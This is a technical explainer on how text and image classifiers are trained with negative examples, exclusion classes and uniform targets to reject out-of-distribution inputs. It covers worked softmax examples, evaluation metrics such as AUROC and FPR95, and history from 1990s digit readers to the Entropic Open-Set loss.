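# Negative training examples and exclusion classes in text and image classifiers

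## Why a classifier needs to be shown what it should not recognise

A classifier is a program that assigns an input, such as a photograph or a sentence, to one of a fixed list of K known classes. Its developers collect labelled examples of each class and adjust the program's parameters until its outputs agree with the labels. Standard training and testing rest on the closed-world assumption that every input the classifier will ever receive belongs to one of these K classes.

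In use, classifiers often receive inputs that belong to none of the classes they were trained on. The ISIC 2019 benchmark for skin-lesion images has eight diagnoses in its training set, but 2,047 of its 8,238 test images, about a quarter, belong to an "unknown" category that has no training images, according to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*. A classifier that can answer only with one of the eight diagnoses will get all 2,047 wrong. Dialogue systems also receive requests they do not support. Larson, Mahendran and colleagues (2019), in *An Evaluation Dataset for Intent Classification and Out-of-Scope Prediction*, call such requests inevitable because most users do not know exactly what a system can do.

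Developers can counter this with negative examples, which are training inputs that belong to none of the known classes. A classifier needs them because of how it arrives at an answer.

### Logits and softmax

The last layer of a neural-network classifier produces one raw score per class, called a logit. A logit can be any number, positive or negative. The softmax function then turns the K logits into K positive numbers that sum to one, which developers read as probabilities. For class i with logit z(i), the formula is

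p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))].

A classifier for cats, dogs and horses might produce the logits 4, 1 and 0 for an image. Their exponentials are 54.6, 2.7 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 58.3, gives rounded probabilities of 0.94 for cat, 0.05 for dog and 0.02 for horse. These logits give the same probabilities even if the image shows a teapot. The three probabilities must sum to one, so any probability taken from one known class must go to another, and the largest is always at least a third.

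Softmax also discards the overall level of the logits. Subtracting 10 from each, which makes them −6, −9 and −10, still gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02. Only the differences between logits affect the result, and because softmax uses an exponential, raising one logit by 1 multiplies that class's share relative to the others by about 2.7. A classifier can therefore label an image "cat" with high confidence when very little in it suggests a cat, provided that even less suggests a dog or a horse.

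Now add a fourth output for everything else, an exclusion class, and suppose its logit for the teapot is 5.

| Output | Logit | Softmax over three classes | Softmax with exclusion class |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat | 4 | 0.94 | 0.26 |
| Dog | 1 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Horse | 0 | 0.02 | under 0.01 |
| Exclusion class | 5 | – | 0.72 |

The cat logit has not changed, but the exclusion class, the fourth output, now receives some of the probability because its logit is 5. The classifier has to learn to produce that logit through training. If developers train it only on cats, dogs and horses, every training step lowers the fourth logit, because the exclusion class is never the correct answer. The classifier needs negative examples for the exclusion class just as it needs pictures of cats for the class "cat".

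Training on known classes also rewards a network only for learning features that separate those classes from one another. RBC Borealis' tutorial *Out-of-distribution II* gives the example of a classifier for jungle, desert and snow scenes. Average colour is enough to tell these green, yellow and white scenes apart, so the network may discard all other information. If it does, it cannot distinguish a white house from snow.

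### Maximum softmax probability

A developer with an ordinary K-class classifier can still try to spot outside inputs by looking for low-confidence predictions. In *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016) proposed using the largest softmax output, called the maximum softmax probability, as the confidence score. If the score falls below a threshold, the system treats the input as out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning it comes from a different source or category than the training data.

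A classifier's maximum softmax probability is not the probability that it is right. In the original tests of using this score to detect unfamiliar inputs, a classifier of handwritten digits gave random noise an average score of 91%. The score could still rank inputs, because real digits tended to score even higher. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) describes the method as a general-purpose baseline that was still not trivial to beat. RBC Borealis is less favourable, citing experiments by Bendale and Boult in which the threshold did not work very well.

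Low confidence by itself also doesn't show that an input is outside the known classes. *Unified Classification and Rejection* (2023) separates ambiguity rejection, where an input could plausibly belong to two known classes, from outlier rejection, where it belongs to none. A blurred animal that might be a cat or a dog can lower the maximum softmax probability as much as a teapot, which is neither.

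### Known and unknown unknowns

Negative examples can cover only part of what lies outside the known classes. Dhamija, Günther and Boult (2018) explain in *Reducing Network Agnostophobia* that the set of all possible classes is infinite and the set of known classes is finite, so infinitely many classes remain, and developers can train on only a small subset of them. The classes in that subset are called known unknowns, and the rest, which the classifier encounters only after training, are called unknown unknowns. Geng, Huang and Chen (2018) add in *Recent Advances in Open Set Recognition* that the known unknowns need not form meaningful classes, so a miscellaneous collection of images is enough.

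In *Beyond Toy Benchmarks*, Shah (2026) trained classifiers to sort photographs of apple leaves into five classes: healthy, scab, rust, frog-eye leaf spot and powdery mildew. For the methods that use negative examples, Shah used 1,600 images from ImageNet-O as the known unknowns. ImageNet-O is a collection of pictures chosen because image classifiers confidently mislabel them. For the unknown unknowns, Shah tested the classifiers on images of cars, surface textures and flowers from other collections, none of which had been used in training.

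CLINC150, a dataset by Larson and colleagues, is a standard case for text. Its known classes are 150 intents of a virtual assistant, such as transferring money or telling a joke. A request that matches none of them is an out-of-scope query. The dataset has 1,200 of these, with 100 for training, 100 for validation and 1,000 for testing. Larson and colleagues split them by the prompt that crowd workers were answering, so a classifier does not train and test on answers to the same prompt.

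Whether training and test outliers come from separate categories affects what a test result means. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2023) report in *OpenOOD v1.5*, a benchmark for OOD detection in images, that these categories overlapped in the benchmark's first version, which turned the task into ordinary supervised classification. A classifier can score well on such a test by recognising known unknowns, so the score does not measure how well it handles unknown unknowns.

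### Near and far

Researchers call outside inputs that closely resemble the known classes "near OOD" and the others "far OOD". For the apple-leaf classifier, Shah counts flowers as near, and cars and textures as far. For the virtual assistant, a request to create a contact for one's mother is near, because the assistant can send her a text message, whereas a sentence from an encyclopaedia article would be far.

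Some text benchmarks deliberately include out-of-scope queries that resemble the known classes. According to *Domain Adaptation in Intent Classification Systems* (2024), BANKING77-OOS keeps 50 of 77 banking intents as known classes and uses queries from the other 27, which are similar in meaning, as out-of-scope examples. It also includes queries from outside banking. In *Are Pre-trained Transformers Robust in Intent Classification?*, Zhang, Hashimoto and colleagues (2021) found that pretrained language models handled out-of-scope queries poorly when they came from the same domain as the known intents.

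There is no agreed way to measure how far an outside dataset is from the training data, though. For CIFAR-10, a benchmark of small colour photographs in ten classes such as aeroplane, bird and truck, OpenOOD v1.5 groups outside datasets by content. Other photographs of objects count as near, while handwritten digits, house numbers, textures and scenery count as far. *Exploiting Local Flatness for Efficient Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2026) uses the same division. For ImageNet, with its thousand varied classes, both works group the datasets by how hard they are to detect, so it is circular to then conclude that near out-of-distribution (OOD) data is harder. *A Systematic Analysis of Out-of-Distribution Detection Under Representation and Training Paradigm Shifts* (2025) instead measures distances between image representations from CLIP, a vision-language model, and sorts the datasets into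 near, mid and far. It places house numbers in the mid group for CIFAR-10, whereas OpenOOD v1.5 places them in the far group. "Near" and "far" are therefore best read as labels specific to each paper and its datasets.

### Three designs

Once developers have decided to let the classifier refuse, they need to decide what a refusal looks like at the output. Three designs recur.

The exclusion class is the K+1th output in the worked example. Papers also call it the reject, background, garbage, abstention or none-of-the-above class. Developers label every negative example with it and train as usual. In CLINC150, it becomes the 151st intent. The classifier then chooses it like any other class, without a separate threshold, though the share of negatives in the training data affects how readily it does so. Dhamija and colleagues point out that this design assumes the negatives are representative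 enough for the classifier to put unknown unknowns in the exclusion class as well. They also object that the network must group all outside inputs in one region of its internal feature space, regardless of which known class each input resembles.

With a uniform target, the network keeps its K outputs and is trained to give every known class a probability of 1/K when the input is a negative example. In the three-class case, the target for the teapot would be 0.33, 0.33 and 0.33. Dhamija and colleagues reason that nothing is known about which class an unknown input relates to, and that a uniform distribution expresses this. In use, the system rejects an input whose maximum softmax probability is low, as with an ordinary classifier, but the training is supposed to make low values more reliable. A low value can still mean either that the input belongs to none of the known classes or that it is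 ambiguous between them.

Other developers replace softmax with an independent yes/no output for each known class. Each logit z passes through the sigmoid function, 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which yields a number between 0 and 1 that does not depend on the other classes. Suppose the logits are −4, −7 and −8. Softmax gives 0.94, 0.05 and 0.02, as in the first example, because the gaps between the logits are the same. The sigmoids give 0.02, 0.001 and 0.0003, so all three answers are no. *DOC* (2017), a text classifier of this kind, rejects an input when every output is below the threshold for its class. *Revisiting One-vs-All Classifiers for Predictive Uncertainty and Out-of-Distribution Detection in Neural Networks* (2020) presents the design as a way to avoid softmax's built-in closed-world assumption. The design needs no outside data, because the examples of each class serve as negatives for all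 the others. The cat output, for example, trains on dogs and horses as non-cats, though these may be poor stand-ins for a teapot. Developers can also add outside negatives, with a target of zero on every output, or combine the design with an exclusion class. Shah's classifier had a sixth yes/no output for the exclusion class beside the five for leaf conditions.

### Two errors

A classifier that can reject inputs can make two kinds of error when deciding whether to do so. It can accept an input that belongs to none of its classes, such as by labelling a teapot "cat", or it can reject a valid input, such as a photo of a real cat. Any change that makes it reject inputs more readily reduces the first error and increases the second.

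How much harm each error does depends on the application. Larson and colleagues consider mistaken acceptance worse for a virtual assistant, because the user receives a completely wrong response, whereas a mistaken rejection only prompts the user to try again. In other settings, a rejection may mean a delayed diagnosis or a deleted post, and the relative harm can differ.

A classifier that rejects everything never accepts an outside input, so the rates of wrong acceptance and wrong rejection are hard to interpret separately. *Agentic Clustering* (2026) gives counts for both on CLINC150. Its classifier wrongly rejected 96 of 4,500 valid queries (2.1%) and accepted 109 of 1,000 out-of-scope queries (10.9%). Not all of the 109 are real mistakes. For example, the dataset labels a request for today's weather forecast as out of scope although it has a weather intent, and the classifier chose that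 intent. Overall accuracy would hide most of this, because if one input in a hundred comes from outside, a system that never rejects anything has a detection accuracy of 99%.

### AUROC and FPR95

Most papers on out-of-distribution (OOD) detection measure how well an OOD score, such as the negative of an input's maximum softmax probability, separates outside inputs from valid ones. They do not report a single pair of error rates, because those rates depend on the threshold. Suppose a developer tests a detector on 20 outside inputs and 20 valid ones and ranks all 40 from the highest OOD score to the lowest.

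| Position in the ranking | Inputs |
|---|---|
| 1–12 | 12 outside |
| 13–14 | 2 valid |
| 15–21 | 7 outside |
| 22–39 | 18 valid |
| 40 | 1 outside |

AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, is the probability that a randomly chosen outside input has a higher OOD score than a randomly chosen valid one. With 20 inputs of each kind, there are 20 × 20 = 400 possible pairs. The top 12 outside inputs each score higher than all 20 valid ones, which gives 240 pairs. The next seven each score higher than 18 valid ones, which adds 126, and the last scores higher than none. The AUROC is 366/400, or 91.5%. A perfect ranking has an AUROC of 100%, and a random ranking averages 50%.

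FPR95 is the false positive rate at a 95% true positive rate, meaning the share of one group that a detector gets wrong when its threshold is set to get 95% of the other group right. The same detector and scores can give different results depending on which group is treated as positive. Suppose a detector ranks 20 valid and 20 outside inputs, with those most likely to be outside first. If the outside inputs are the positive group, the threshold has to catch 19 of them, which in this ranking puts it just below position 21. Two valid inputs rank above it, so the FPR95 is 2/20, or 10%. If the valid inputs are the positive group, the threshold has to accept 19 of them, which puts it between positions 13 and 14. Eight outside inputs rank below it and are accepted, so the FPR95 is 8/20, or 40%.

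Papers differ on which group they treat as positive when they report FPR95. Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich (2018), in *Deep Anomaly Detection with Outlier Exposure*, treat OOD inputs as positive, so their FPR95 is the share of valid inputs that raise a false alarm. *Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2024), a survey, defines it as the share of OOD inputs that the detector mistakes for valid ones. *OpenMIBOOD* (2025), a medical-imaging benchmark, names OOD as the positive class but sets the threshold at 95% of the in-distribution data. Humblot-Renaux, Escalera and Moeslund (2023), in *Beyond AUROC & co. for evaluating out-of-distribution detection performance*, point out that these are different metrics with the same name, and that some papers do not state which convention they use. FPR95 values from two papers are comparable only if both set the threshold at 95% of the same group. AUROC does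 not have this problem because swapping the positive and negative groups and reversing the sign of the score leaves it unchanged.

By this measure, the maximum softmax probability has a mixed record. Hendrycks and Gimpel obtained an AUROC of 90% for telling noise from digits, even though their digit classifier gave noise an average confidence of 91%. On apple leaves, Shah found an AUROC of 78% for textures but only 48% for cars and 42% for flowers. The last two are worse than guessing, and the classifier tended to be more confident about a flower than about a leaf. Independent yes/no outputs, also without outside training data, raised the figures for cars and flowers to 75% and 79%. These results come from one small dataset and one network, but the poor result for cars is concerning because Shah had chosen them as the easiest case.

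A detector with a good AUROC still needs a suitable threshold. Humblot-Renaux and colleagues tested ODIN, a refinement of the maximum softmax probability, on a CIFAR-10 classifier with house numbers as the outside inputs, and measured an AUROC of 89.9%. At a threshold that rejected 5% of valid images, the detector missed 50.9% of the house numbers. When they set the threshold using a separate outlier dataset, it missed only 17.0% but rejected 19.6% of valid images. They recommend choosing one threshold without looking at the final test data and keeping it for every outside dataset, because a deployed system cannot adjust its threshold to a kind of input that nobody has seen yet.

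## 1990–2016: rubbish images, background classes and fooling images

By the end of the 1980s, neural networks that read handwritten digits could already reject an image. LeCun, Boser and colleagues (1989), in *Handwritten Digit Recognition with a Back-Propagation Network*, reported a 1% error rate on US zip-code digits, with about 9% of the digits rejected. Those figures come from images of digits, so they don't show how the network would treat a smudge or a letter.

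A machine that reads whole zip codes constantly has to deal with non-digits, because it must first cut the image into single characters and some cuts go wrong. Denker and Burges (1992), in *Image Segmentation and Recognition*, give the example of a handwritten "35133" in which the top stroke of the 5 has come loose and touches the 1 beside it. If the machine cuts in the wrong place, the 5 loses its top stroke and the 1 gains it, becoming a well-formed 7. The machine then reads the zip code as "35733". The only sign of the mistake is that the 5 is now poorly formed. Softmax hides this by giving "5" a probability near 100%, because the fragment is almost certainly a 5 if it is a digit at all.

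### A fixed "none of the above" term

Matan, Kiang and colleagues (1990), in *Handwritten character recognition using neural network architectures*, dealt with this by changing the softmax formula. As Dhamija and colleagues describe it, they added a constant term to the denominator:

p(i) = exp(z(i)) / [exp(α) + exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))].

The extra term works like another output whose logit is always α, and Matan and colleagues regarded this output as meaning "none of the above". Unlike the logit of an exclusion class, α is the same for every input and training never adjusts it. The extra term makes the probabilities depend on the overall level of the logits, which has no effect in ordinary softmax. With α set to 0, the two sets of logits from the cat, dog and horse example no longer give the same probabilities.

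| Logits for cat, dog, horse | "Cat" under ordinary softmax | "Cat" with the extra term | Share of the extra term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4, 1, 0 | 0.94 | 0.92 | 0.02 |
| −6, −9, −10 | 0.94 | 0.002 | 0.997 |

The extra term also changes what the network learns. The usual training loss is the negative logarithm of the probability given to the correct class. For a picture of a cat with the logits in the bottom row, that loss is 0.07 under ordinary softmax, so training changes little. With the extra term the loss is 6.0, and training raises the cat logit until it is well above α. Nothing in training lowers the logits for a teapot, because the training data contain no teapots, so the method works only to the extent that unfamiliar images happen to produce low logits.

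Denker and Burges built a similar device into their zip-code reader. Each segment had a "junk unit" with its output fixed at −0.8, while the ordinary outputs normally ran from −1 to +1. They also applied a slight downward pressure to the ordinary outputs, which drifted down until the junk unit began to affect the result.

Denker and Burges did not collect negative examples, but their reader also got some from its training. They trained it on whole zip codes, and each step raised the score of the correct reading and lowered the scores of the others, including readings based on wrong cuts. Badly cut fragments therefore served as negatives. This causes a problem when a fragment looks just like a real digit, as the false 7 in "35733" does. Training lowers its score as a 7, but the real 7s in other images push the score back up. Denker and Burges expected the network to end up assigning "7" a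 probability below 100%, which they thought reasonable.

When both systems were set to read 60% of 1,000 zip codes correctly, the new reader made 14 errors and the researchers' previous one made 18. They called the results preliminary. The two systems also differed in how they divided the image and how they were trained, so the improvement can't be credited to the junk unit.

Bromley and Denker (1993), in *Improving Rejection Performance on Handwritten Digits by Training with "Rubbish"*, deliberately included negative examples in the training data for a digit reader. Vasconcelos (1995), in *An Investigation of Feedforward Neural Networks*, calls this negative training. He traces it to work by Linden and Kindermann in 1989 and counts Bromley and Denker among those who re-used it. He says developers can either add an exclusion class or train all the original outputs to be low for negative examples.

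### Why decision regions stay open

A classifier's decision region for a class is the set of all inputs that it assigns to that class. *Denoising Autoencoders for Overgeneralization in Neural Networks* (2017) illustrates a problem with these regions using a classifier trained only on the digits 0 and 6. A single straight boundary divides all possible images between the two classes. A 9 falls on the same side as the 6, so the classifier labels it "6".

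Vasconcelos explains why networks with several layers have the same problem. He studied the multilayer perceptron, in which each hidden unit multiplies its inputs by learned weights, adds them up and passes the sum through a sigmoid. Each unit divides the input space in two with a flat boundary. Its output is near 0 on one side and near 1 on the other, and it stays there no matter how far an input lies from the boundary.

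A case with a single measurement x shows the effect. Suppose the examples of class A lie around x = 2 and those of class B around x = −2, and the network learns the output 1 / (1 + exp(−3x)) for class A. At x = 2 the output is 0.998. At x = 100, where there were no training examples, it is even closer to 1. Nothing in the training data required a second boundary beyond the examples of class A, because one boundary at zero already separates the two classes.

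Negative examples give the network a reason to close both regions. If developers add negatives at x = 4 and x = −4, the network can fit them only by adding boundaries at around 3 and −3. With two measurements, enclosing a region takes at least three straight boundaries, and the negatives have to surround the class.

Vasconcelos tested this with two measurements and two classes. He accepted an answer only if the winning output exceeded the other by 0.65. Without negatives, the network classified the vast majority of points, including those at the far edges of the space, and rejected only those in a valley between the two classes. A network trained on nine classes behaved similarly. When he surrounded the two classes with negative points, the regions the network assigned to them became closed.

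He had placed those points by hand, but surrounding a class of images with negatives is harder. Vasconcelos's digit images had 16 × 24 = 384 pixels, and his network had 80 hidden units. Each unit responds to one weighted sum of the pixels, so an image can change in at least 384 − 80 = 304 independent directions without affecting any of the 80 sums or the output. This is true whichever negatives the developer chose. Limits on pixel values restrict how far such a change can go but don't prevent it.

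### Random negatives against real letters

Vasconcelos trained one network on 1,000 handwritten digits from British mail and another on the same digits plus random patterns of black and white pixels as negatives. He tested both on 2,000 other digits and on 7,800 handwritten letters, which the networks should have rejected. Each network accepted an answer only if the highest output exceeded the others by a set margin.

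| Margin | Without negatives: digits read correctly | Without negatives: letters rejected | With negatives: digits read correctly | With negatives: letters rejected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.15 | 89.4% | 17% | 87.2% | 28% |
| 0.25 | 88.2% | 25% | 86.2% | 36% |
| 0.35 | 84.4% | 32% | 80.3% | 48% |
| 0.45 | 80.8% | 46% | 79.4% | 56% |
| 0.55 | 81.3% | 48% | 80.2% | 53% |
| 0.65 | 72.9% | 64% | 78.4% | 60% |

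At all but the strictest margin, negative training raised the share of rejected letters by 5 to 16 percentage points. Part of this gain comes from the network rejecting more of everything, since it also read fewer digits correctly. A fairer comparison, between margins at which the two networks read about the same share of digits, shows a small benefit. The network without negatives read 88.2% of digits and rejected 25% of letters at a margin of 0.25, while the one with negatives read 87.2% and rejected 28% at 0.15.

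Letters are hard for a digit classifier to reject. At a margin of 0.25, the network trained without negatives accepted 288 of 300 Os as zeros and 261 of 300 Zs as twos. A handwritten O and a zero can have the same shape, so no training set could separate them completely. Random pixels are also a poor substitute for letters, because they contain no pen strokes. Vasconcelos concluded that the method depends on negatives that represent the inputs to be rejected, and that developers often can't obtain them.

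He preferred changes to the network that needed no negatives. One was the guard unit, which stores the average image of a class and rejects the network's answer if the input differs too much from that average. *Efficient detection of spurious inputs for improving the robustness of MLP networks* (Vasconcelos, Fairhurst and Bisset, 1995) compared negative training with two other changes. One replaced the sigmoid with a Gaussian, which falls towards zero on both sides of its peak. A Gaussian unit therefore responds strongly only in a band of the input space, whereas a sigmoid unit responds to everything on one side of a boundary.

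### The background class in object detection

Computer vision adopted the exclusion class on a large scale in object detection, where a system must both find and name the objects in a photograph. Most of any photograph shows none of the objects on the system's list, so the classifier needs a background class to assign to those parts.

A detector starts with candidate regions, which are rectangles that might contain an object. Older detectors slid a window across the image. Later ones used a separate component to propose likely rectangles, or placed a fixed set of rectangles, called anchor boxes, at regular positions. One image can yield thousands of candidates. The classifier then assigns each candidate to one of the known classes or to the background.

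Annotators draw a box around each object that belongs to a known class, and the training program labels these candidates by how much they overlap with those boxes. The usual measure is intersection over union, the area that two rectangles share divided by the total area they cover. Suppose an annotator has drawn a box of 100 × 100 pixels around a dog. A candidate of the same size, 20 pixels to the right, shares 8,000 pixels with the box, and together they cover 12,000, so the overlap is 0.67. A candidate 60 pixels to the right shares 4,000 out of 16,000, or 0.25. With a threshold of 0.5, a common choice, the first candidate becomes an example of "dog" and the second becomes an example of background, even though it contains part of the dog.

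The rule produces negatives with almost no effort, but far too many of them. If 20 candidates out of 10,020 show an object, a classifier that always answers "background" is right 99.8% of the time. Easy negatives, which the classifier already gets right, also dominate training. If the classifier gives the correct answer a probability of 0.99 for each of the 10,000 background regions and only 0.1 for each of the 20 objects, the loss is about 0.01 per background region and 2.3 per object. The background regions then contribute about 100 to the total loss, and the objects only 46.

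Hard-negative mining removes most of the easy negatives. Developers train a first version of the detector, run it on the training images and collect the background regions that it mistakes, or nearly mistakes, for objects. They then train it on the objects and these hard negatives, and can repeat the process with the improved detector. Other versions select negatives during training by ranking the background regions in each batch by their loss and keeping those with the highest, for example three for every object. In a batch with 20 objects and 10,000 background regions, that leaves 60 background regions. The selection soon drops a region of plain sky but keeps a dog-shaped bush. The method also tends to collect labelling mistakes, because a real dog that the annotator missed looks like a very hard negative.

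Focal loss, introduced in 2017, keeps all the regions but gives the easy ones less weight. If p is the probability that the classifier gives to the correct answer, the usual loss is −log(p), and focal loss multiplies it by (1 − p)^γ. With γ = 2, a common choice, the multiplier is 0.01² = 0.0001 for a background region with p = 0.99 and 0.9² = 0.81 for an object with p = 0.1. In total, 10,000 such background regions contribute about 0.01 to the loss, and 20 such objects contribute about 37.

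Both remedies help a detector make better use of its background examples, but neither adds new kinds of object to them. If a training photograph contains a teapot and teapots are not on the list of classes, the overlap rule labels the teapot as background. The detector gets no such training on objects that never appear in the training photographs.

Standard benchmarks did little to expose this gap. Dhamija and colleagues, who argue against background classes, write that the training negatives are representative by construction in most academic datasets, including PASCAL and MS-COCO, two collections of photographs widely used to test detectors. The training and test photographs come from the same collection, so most unlisted objects in the test photographs are known unknowns, the kinds of object that the detector has already trained on as background.

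Detection benchmarks usually measure precision, the share of a detector's reported objects that are correct. This score also depends on how many unlisted objects the test photographs contain. Suppose a detector finds 900 listed objects and mistakes one in ten unlisted objects for a listed one. If the test photographs contain 100 unlisted objects, it makes 10 false reports and its precision is 98.9%. If the photographs it processes in use contain 10,000, it makes 1,000 false reports and its precision drops to 47%, although the detector has not changed. In 2018, Dhamija and colleagues still knew of no formal test of the background class on unknown unknowns.

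### Retraining on fooling images

Nguyen, Yosinski and Clune (2014), in *Deep Neural Networks are Easily Fooled*, tested an exclusion class more harshly, by searching for images that would get past it. They used one network that read MNIST's handwritten digits with an error rate of 0.94% and another that sorted photographs into the thousand ImageNet classes with an error rate of 42.6%.

Their search imitated evolution. It started with simple images, changed them at random and kept a changed image whenever the network gave it a higher probability for some class than any earlier image had reached for that class. To produce regular patterns instead of static, they generated each image with a compositional pattern-producing network (CPPN), a small formula that calculates a pixel's brightness or colour from its position. Random changes to the formula produce stripes, grids and symmetrical shapes.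 After 200 rounds, the digit network gave the images a median confidence of 99.99%, though none of them looked like digits to a person. For ImageNet, the median after 5,000 rounds was 88.1%, compared with 60.3% for real ImageNet photographs.

The explanation of fooling images in "Deep Neural Networks Are Easily Fooled" resembles Vasconcelos's account of open regions. A network that learns only to separate classes can assign a class a much larger part of the input space than the class's training examples occupy. An image deep inside that part can receive high confidence while looking nothing like the class.

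Nguyen and colleagues then retrained the networks with the fooling images as an added class. For MNIST, they put 6,000 of them in an eleventh class, about as many as each digit had. They trained a new network on the enlarged dataset, evolved new images to fool it, added 1,000 of those to the eleventh class and trained again. They repeated this until they had retrained the network 14 times, by which point fooling images made up about a quarter of the training set. For ImageNet, they retrained once, with 9,000 fooling images in a 1,001st class.

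| Median confidence in newly evolved images | MNIST | ImageNet |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 99.99% | 88.1% |
| After retraining once | 97.42% | 11.7% |
| After retraining 14 times | 99.15% | – |

Retraining did almost nothing to protect the digit network. The median fell to 72.5% and 76.1% in two of the rounds, but rose to over 97% in the round after each. The ImageNet network became much harder to fool, and its error rate on ordinary photographs stayed at 42.6%. But the added class had about seven times as many images as an ordinary class, and without that imbalance the retraining did not prevent fooling.

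Nguyen and colleagues suspect the results differed because CPPN images are easier to tell apart from photographs than from handwritten digits. Photographs have textures, shadows and irregular detail that smooth CPPN patterns lack, so the ImageNet network could learn to recognise the CPPN's style. An MNIST digit is a few plain strokes on an empty background, and a CPPN can draw something similar.

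A further test supports this explanation for ImageNet. Nguyen and colleagues took 70 CPPN images from Picbreeder, a website where people breed pictures of recognisable things by choosing the ones they like. The retrained network classified 45 of them (64%) as fooling images, although it had never trained on recognisable CPPN images. It had learned features that recognisable and unrecognisable CPPN images share. The new attack also used CPPN images, so the fall to 11.7% is evidence of protection against one kind of generator, not against unrecognisable images in general.

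The MNIST experiment shows that regions of high confidence remained after every round of retraining, but it does not measure how often an ordinary non-digit, such as a stray mark on an envelope, would fall into one. Each new set of images came from a search aimed at the latest network's weaknesses, which is not how ordinary non-digits arise.

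## 2017–2018: training for low confidence instead of adding a class

Nguyen and colleagues had put their fooling images into an added class. Two papers from 2017 and 2018 instead trained the network to give negative examples equal probabilities on all known classes (the uniform target). Outlier Exposure, also from 2018, uses the same target with large collections of real outliers. The papers differ in where the negatives come from and in what else they require of the network.

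### A generator of borderline images

*Training Confidence-calibrated Classifiers for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2017) adds a penalty to the usual training loss. For each negative example, the penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the uniform distribution and the classifier's output. It measures how far apart the two are and is zero only when the classifier gives every class the same probability. A weight, β, balances the penalty against accuracy on the known classes.

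Nobody can sample everything outside the known classes, so Lee and colleagues looked for the negatives that would help most. They first trained a small network on two clusters of points in a plane. With 100 negatives drawn from a square spanning −50 to 50 on each axis, the network stayed overconfident in places near the clusters. When they drew the 100 negatives from a square spanning −20 to 20 instead, it was confident only on the clusters, even when they tested it over the larger square. The smaller square has less than a sixth of the area, so the same number of points covers the area around the clusters much more densely.

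For images, Lee and colleagues produced such negatives with a generative adversarial network, in which a generator turns random numbers into images and a discriminator estimates whether an image is real or generated. The generator is ordinarily trained only to make images that the discriminator rates as real, so its images come to resemble the training data. Lee and colleagues also penalised it for images that the classifier labelled confidently. The generated images should therefore lie at the edges of the known classes, close to the training data but unlike typical members of any class. Each round of training updates the discriminator, then the generator, then the classifier, which learns to assign equal probability to every class for the generated images.

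The table gives results for networks that classify CIFAR-10 photographs. Each figure is the share of outside images a network rejected when its threshold was set to accept 95% of valid ones. Two of the networks were trained with real images of house numbers as negatives, one with the uniform target and one with an exclusion class.

| Test images | No negatives | House numbers, uniform target | House numbers, exclusion class | Generated images, uniform target |
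|---|---|---|---|---|
| House numbers | 13.7% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 25.4% |
| TinyImageNet (objects) | 13.6% | 9.9% | 0.0% | 35.0% |
| LSUN (scenes) | 14.0% | 10.5% | 0.0% | 39.1% |

Both networks trained with house numbers as negatives rejected nearly all new house numbers, but they did worse on photographs than the network trained without negatives. The exclusion class rejected less than 5% of photographs, which is fewer than a detector that guessed would reject. Lee and colleagues attribute this to overfitting to the negatives. A photograph of a bedroom looks even less like a house number than some CIFAR-10 images do, so a network that has learned to recognise house numbers will rank it among the valid inputs. The uniform target did better than the exclusion class, but with such narrow negatives neither design was usable on photographs.

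The reverse experiment, with house numbers as the known classes and CIFAR-10 photographs as negatives, worked much better. Training with the uniform target raised the share of TinyImageNet images rejected from 49.0% to 100%, which suggests that training on varied photographs helps a network reject other photographs.

The generated images helped on all three test sets, although the network still missed more than 60% of the outside images in each. These figures are probably optimistic because the test categories influenced the training. Lee and colleagues used 1,000 images from each outside dataset to choose β, the batch size and the learning rate, and they reported the best test result for each method.

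Vernekar, Gaurav and colleagues (2019), in *Analysis of Confident-Classifiers for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, also questioned whether the generator finds the edges by itself. In Lee and colleagues' demonstration with points in a plane, the generator worked with a classifier that had already been trained on negatives near the clusters. When Vernekar and colleagues trained the generator and classifier together from the start, the generated points lay close to the clusters but covered only part of their edges. They recommended an exclusion class instead.

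### The one-region objection

Dhamija and colleagues used real negatives and gave a geometric reason for avoiding an exclusion class. The layer before the logits outputs a list of numbers, the feature vector F. Each class has a list of weights, W(i), and its logit is the dot product W(i)·F, the sum of the products of matching entries. A class therefore gets a high logit when F is long and points in a similar direction to that class's weights.

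A classifier predicts the exclusion class when that class's logit exceeds every other logit. Each comparison divides the space of feature vectors along a flat boundary, so the vectors that pass every comparison form a single convex region. Dhamija and colleagues object that every input from outside the known classes has to land in this region. For example, a handwritten letter that shares most of its strokes with a 7 must produce features in the same region as photographs of frogs, separated from the 7s by a boundary.

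Low confidence is possible in more of the feature space than an added class would occupy. Softmax gives all classes similar probabilities when the feature vector F is short, because all the logits are then near zero, and it divides the probability between two classes when F lies between them. Dhamija and colleagues argue that an outside input can therefore share features with a known class as long as its F is short. They also expect the network to use less of its capacity to learn what the negatives look like.

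Every known class also has just one region, which weakens the objection. ImageNet classifiers put very different-looking objects into one class, and two inputs in the same region can still be far apart. The restriction matters only if the network cannot learn features that bring varied outside inputs to the same side of those boundaries, and only experiments can show whether it can.

### The Entropic Open-Set loss

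For an input from known class i, the Entropic Open-Set loss is the usual −log p(i). For a negative example, it is the average of that quantity over all known classes:

J = −(1/K) × [log p(1) + … + log p(K)].

This is Lee and colleagues' penalty plus the constant log K, so without the weight β the two have the same effect on training.

Equal outputs minimise J because the average of several numbers' logarithms is never greater than the logarithm of the numbers' average. The K outputs sum to one, so their average is always 1/K, and J cannot fall below log K. It reaches log K only when all the outputs are equal. For the teapot with logits 4, 1 and 0 for cat, dog and horse, J is 2.40, while the minimum for three classes is log 3, or 1.10.

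The gradient shows how training gets there. The logarithm of p(i) is z(i) minus the logarithm of the softmax denominator, so

J = log[exp(z(1)) + … + exp(z(K))] − (1/K) × [z(1) + … + z(K)].

Differentiating the first term with respect to z(i) gives p(i), and differentiating the second gives 1/K. The gradient on each logit is therefore

p(i) − 1/K.

Training moves each logit in the opposite direction to its gradient, so it lowers the logit of any class with more than an equal share of the probability and raises the logit of any class with less.

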